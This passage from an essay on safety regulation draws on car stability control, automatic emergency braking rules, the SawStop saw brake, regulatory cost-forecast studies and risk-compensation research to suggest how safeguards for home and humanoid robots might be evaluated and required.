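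In 2011, about 23% of vehicles had stability control, according to NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts*, and the later estimate is that it saved 859 lives that year. If benefits grow in proportion to the number of equipped vehicles, equipping every vehicle would save roughly 3,700 lives a year, 30% fewer than the low end of the forecast.

Two factors probably explain most of that gap. American road deaths fell by about a quarter between 2005, the forecast's base year, and 2011, so there were fewer lives to save, and the later count leaves out crashes between vehicles. The technology worked about as well as expected. NHTSA had predicted 34% fewer single-vehicle crashes for passenger cars and 59% for SUVs, which is close to the measured reductions in deaths. Even if the rule saved 30% fewer lives than the low forecast, it would still have been well worth its cost.

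Nobody can check the forecast for the rule alone this way, because that would require knowing how many cars would have had stability control without the rule.

Much of this method would work for robots. A government could let manufacturers introduce a safeguard voluntarily, compare robots with and without it, and require it once the benefit was clear. The comparison would require a list of which models have the safeguard and a record of every serious injury. American researchers had both for cars, and China's register of humanoids could supply the list for robots. But seven years passed between the stability control forecast and the 2014 evaluation. A robot updated monthly would go through 84 software versions in that time, so an average over all of them might be a poor guide to the latest.

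Anti-lock brakes accounted for $368 of the $479, and stability control for only $111, because it builds on the same equipment. A movement filter may likewise be cheap to add to a robot that already has good sensors and a safety controller, but expensive otherwise.

### Automatic emergency braking: a requirement ahead of the technology

In 2021, Congress ordered a standard for systems that brake automatically when a crash is imminent. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) explains that the resulting 2024 rule requires new cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles per hour and to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. NHTSA predicted that each year the rule would save at least 360 lives, prevent more than 24,000 injuries and cost about $354 million. Even without counting the prevented injuries, that is roughly $1 million per life saved, far below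 the value of a statistical life.

Carmakers called the rule expensive and said it would frustrate drivers without improving safety much. They sued in January 2025, and the court has put the case on hold. On 24 November 2026, the agency proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* explains that 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. In *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, Perez (2026) quotes a safety group that calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

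The agency's forecast allows a rough estimate of how many deaths the delay would cause. Over their lifetimes, the cars sold in one year should save about as many lives as a fully equipped fleet saves in a year. The two-year delay would therefore lead to about 720 more deaths, if carmakers made no improvements before the new deadline and could have met the original one. Neither condition is likely to hold completely, so the actual number is probably lower.

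Nearly all new cars can brake automatically because of a voluntary agreement that 20 carmakers made in 2016. They completed it this year, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). But the agreement sets a low standard. A car approaching an obstacle at 25 miles per hour qualifies if it slows by 10, so it can still hit the obstacle at 15. Many current models do much better, partly because IIHS publishes ratings from harder tests.

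A similar agreement could put person detectors on most robots quickly, and public ratings could push manufacturers to improve them. Buyers would still need to know what the detectors can detect. Cars mainly have to recognise what is ahead of them on a road, and after years of mass production they still do this poorly in the dark. A home robot also has to detect a baby crawling up behind it in a dim hallway. A legal deadline could pass before robots can do this, so a rule should also require precautions until they can, such as moving slowly.

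Needless stops are dangerous for cars as well as humanoids. NHTSA is asking for data on cars that brake when nothing is in the way, because unexpected braking can cause a crash.

### Do regulators overestimate costs?

SawStop predicted that the saw brake would add $193 to the retail price of a bench saw, in 2021 dollars, while the midpoint of the manufacturers' range was $651. Both sides had an interest in their answer, and CPSC sensibly calculated with both. It also expected costs to fall after about five years as the technology matured.

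Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, compared forecasts with later assessments for 28 rules, mainly American environmental and workplace rules. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for only three. This is weak evidence that safety turns out cheaper than expected, though it is often taken as proof. For rules from the environmental and workplace safety agencies, forecasts of the cost per unit of improvement were too low about as often as they were too high. Total costs were lower than forecast partly because the rules had less effect than the agencies had predicted, for example because some companies didn't comply. In those cases the benefits were probably smaller too.

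In 2005, the White House budget office reviewed 47 rules and also found that agencies had overestimated benefits relative to costs more often than they had underestimated them.

A forecast that robot safeguards will become cheaper needs a specific reason. Mass production is a good reason to expect cheaper laser scanners, but it doesn't reduce the time a robot loses by slowing down near people.

### Do people cancel the benefit by taking more risks?

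The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that drivers in safer cars drive more dangerously. He concluded that American safety rules had not reduced total road deaths, because additional pedestrian deaths had offset the lives saved inside cars.

Later evidence mostly contradicts the idea that the benefit disappears entirely. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that wearing seat belts reduced total deaths, though by less than NHTSA had assumed. It found no significant support for the claim that belts make people drive carelessly. The stability control figures also come from real crashes, so they include any change in how people drove. But they exclude crashes that began with a car hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, the people Peltzman was most worried about.

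Woodworkers raised the same objection to the saw brake, that it would make users careless. CPSC replied that few people would be careless around a spinning blade, even one that should only nick them, but admitted that it couldn't predict their behaviour. SawStop reported more than 7,000 activations without a severe injury. That is strong evidence that the brake works when someone touches the blade, but it doesn't show whether users have more accidents of other kinds, such as the saw throwing wood back at them.

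The more effective a safeguard is, the more extra risk people would have to take to cancel its benefit. If a safeguard prevents a share E of accidents, people would have to create 1 / (1 − E) times as many dangerous situations to bring accidents back to the old level. That is 1.6 times as many for stability control in passenger cars, and ten times as many for a safeguard that prevents 90% of accidents.

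A tenfold rise in the number of dangerous situations is implausible for someone using a saw, who would be risking their own fingers. It is less implausible for a home robot, because parents would be taking the extra risk on their child's behalf. If they start leaving a toddler alone with the robot every day because they trust it to stop, dangerous situations could rise far more than tenfold. A trial in homes should therefore record how much time children spend alone with the robot, as well as how often it hurts someone.
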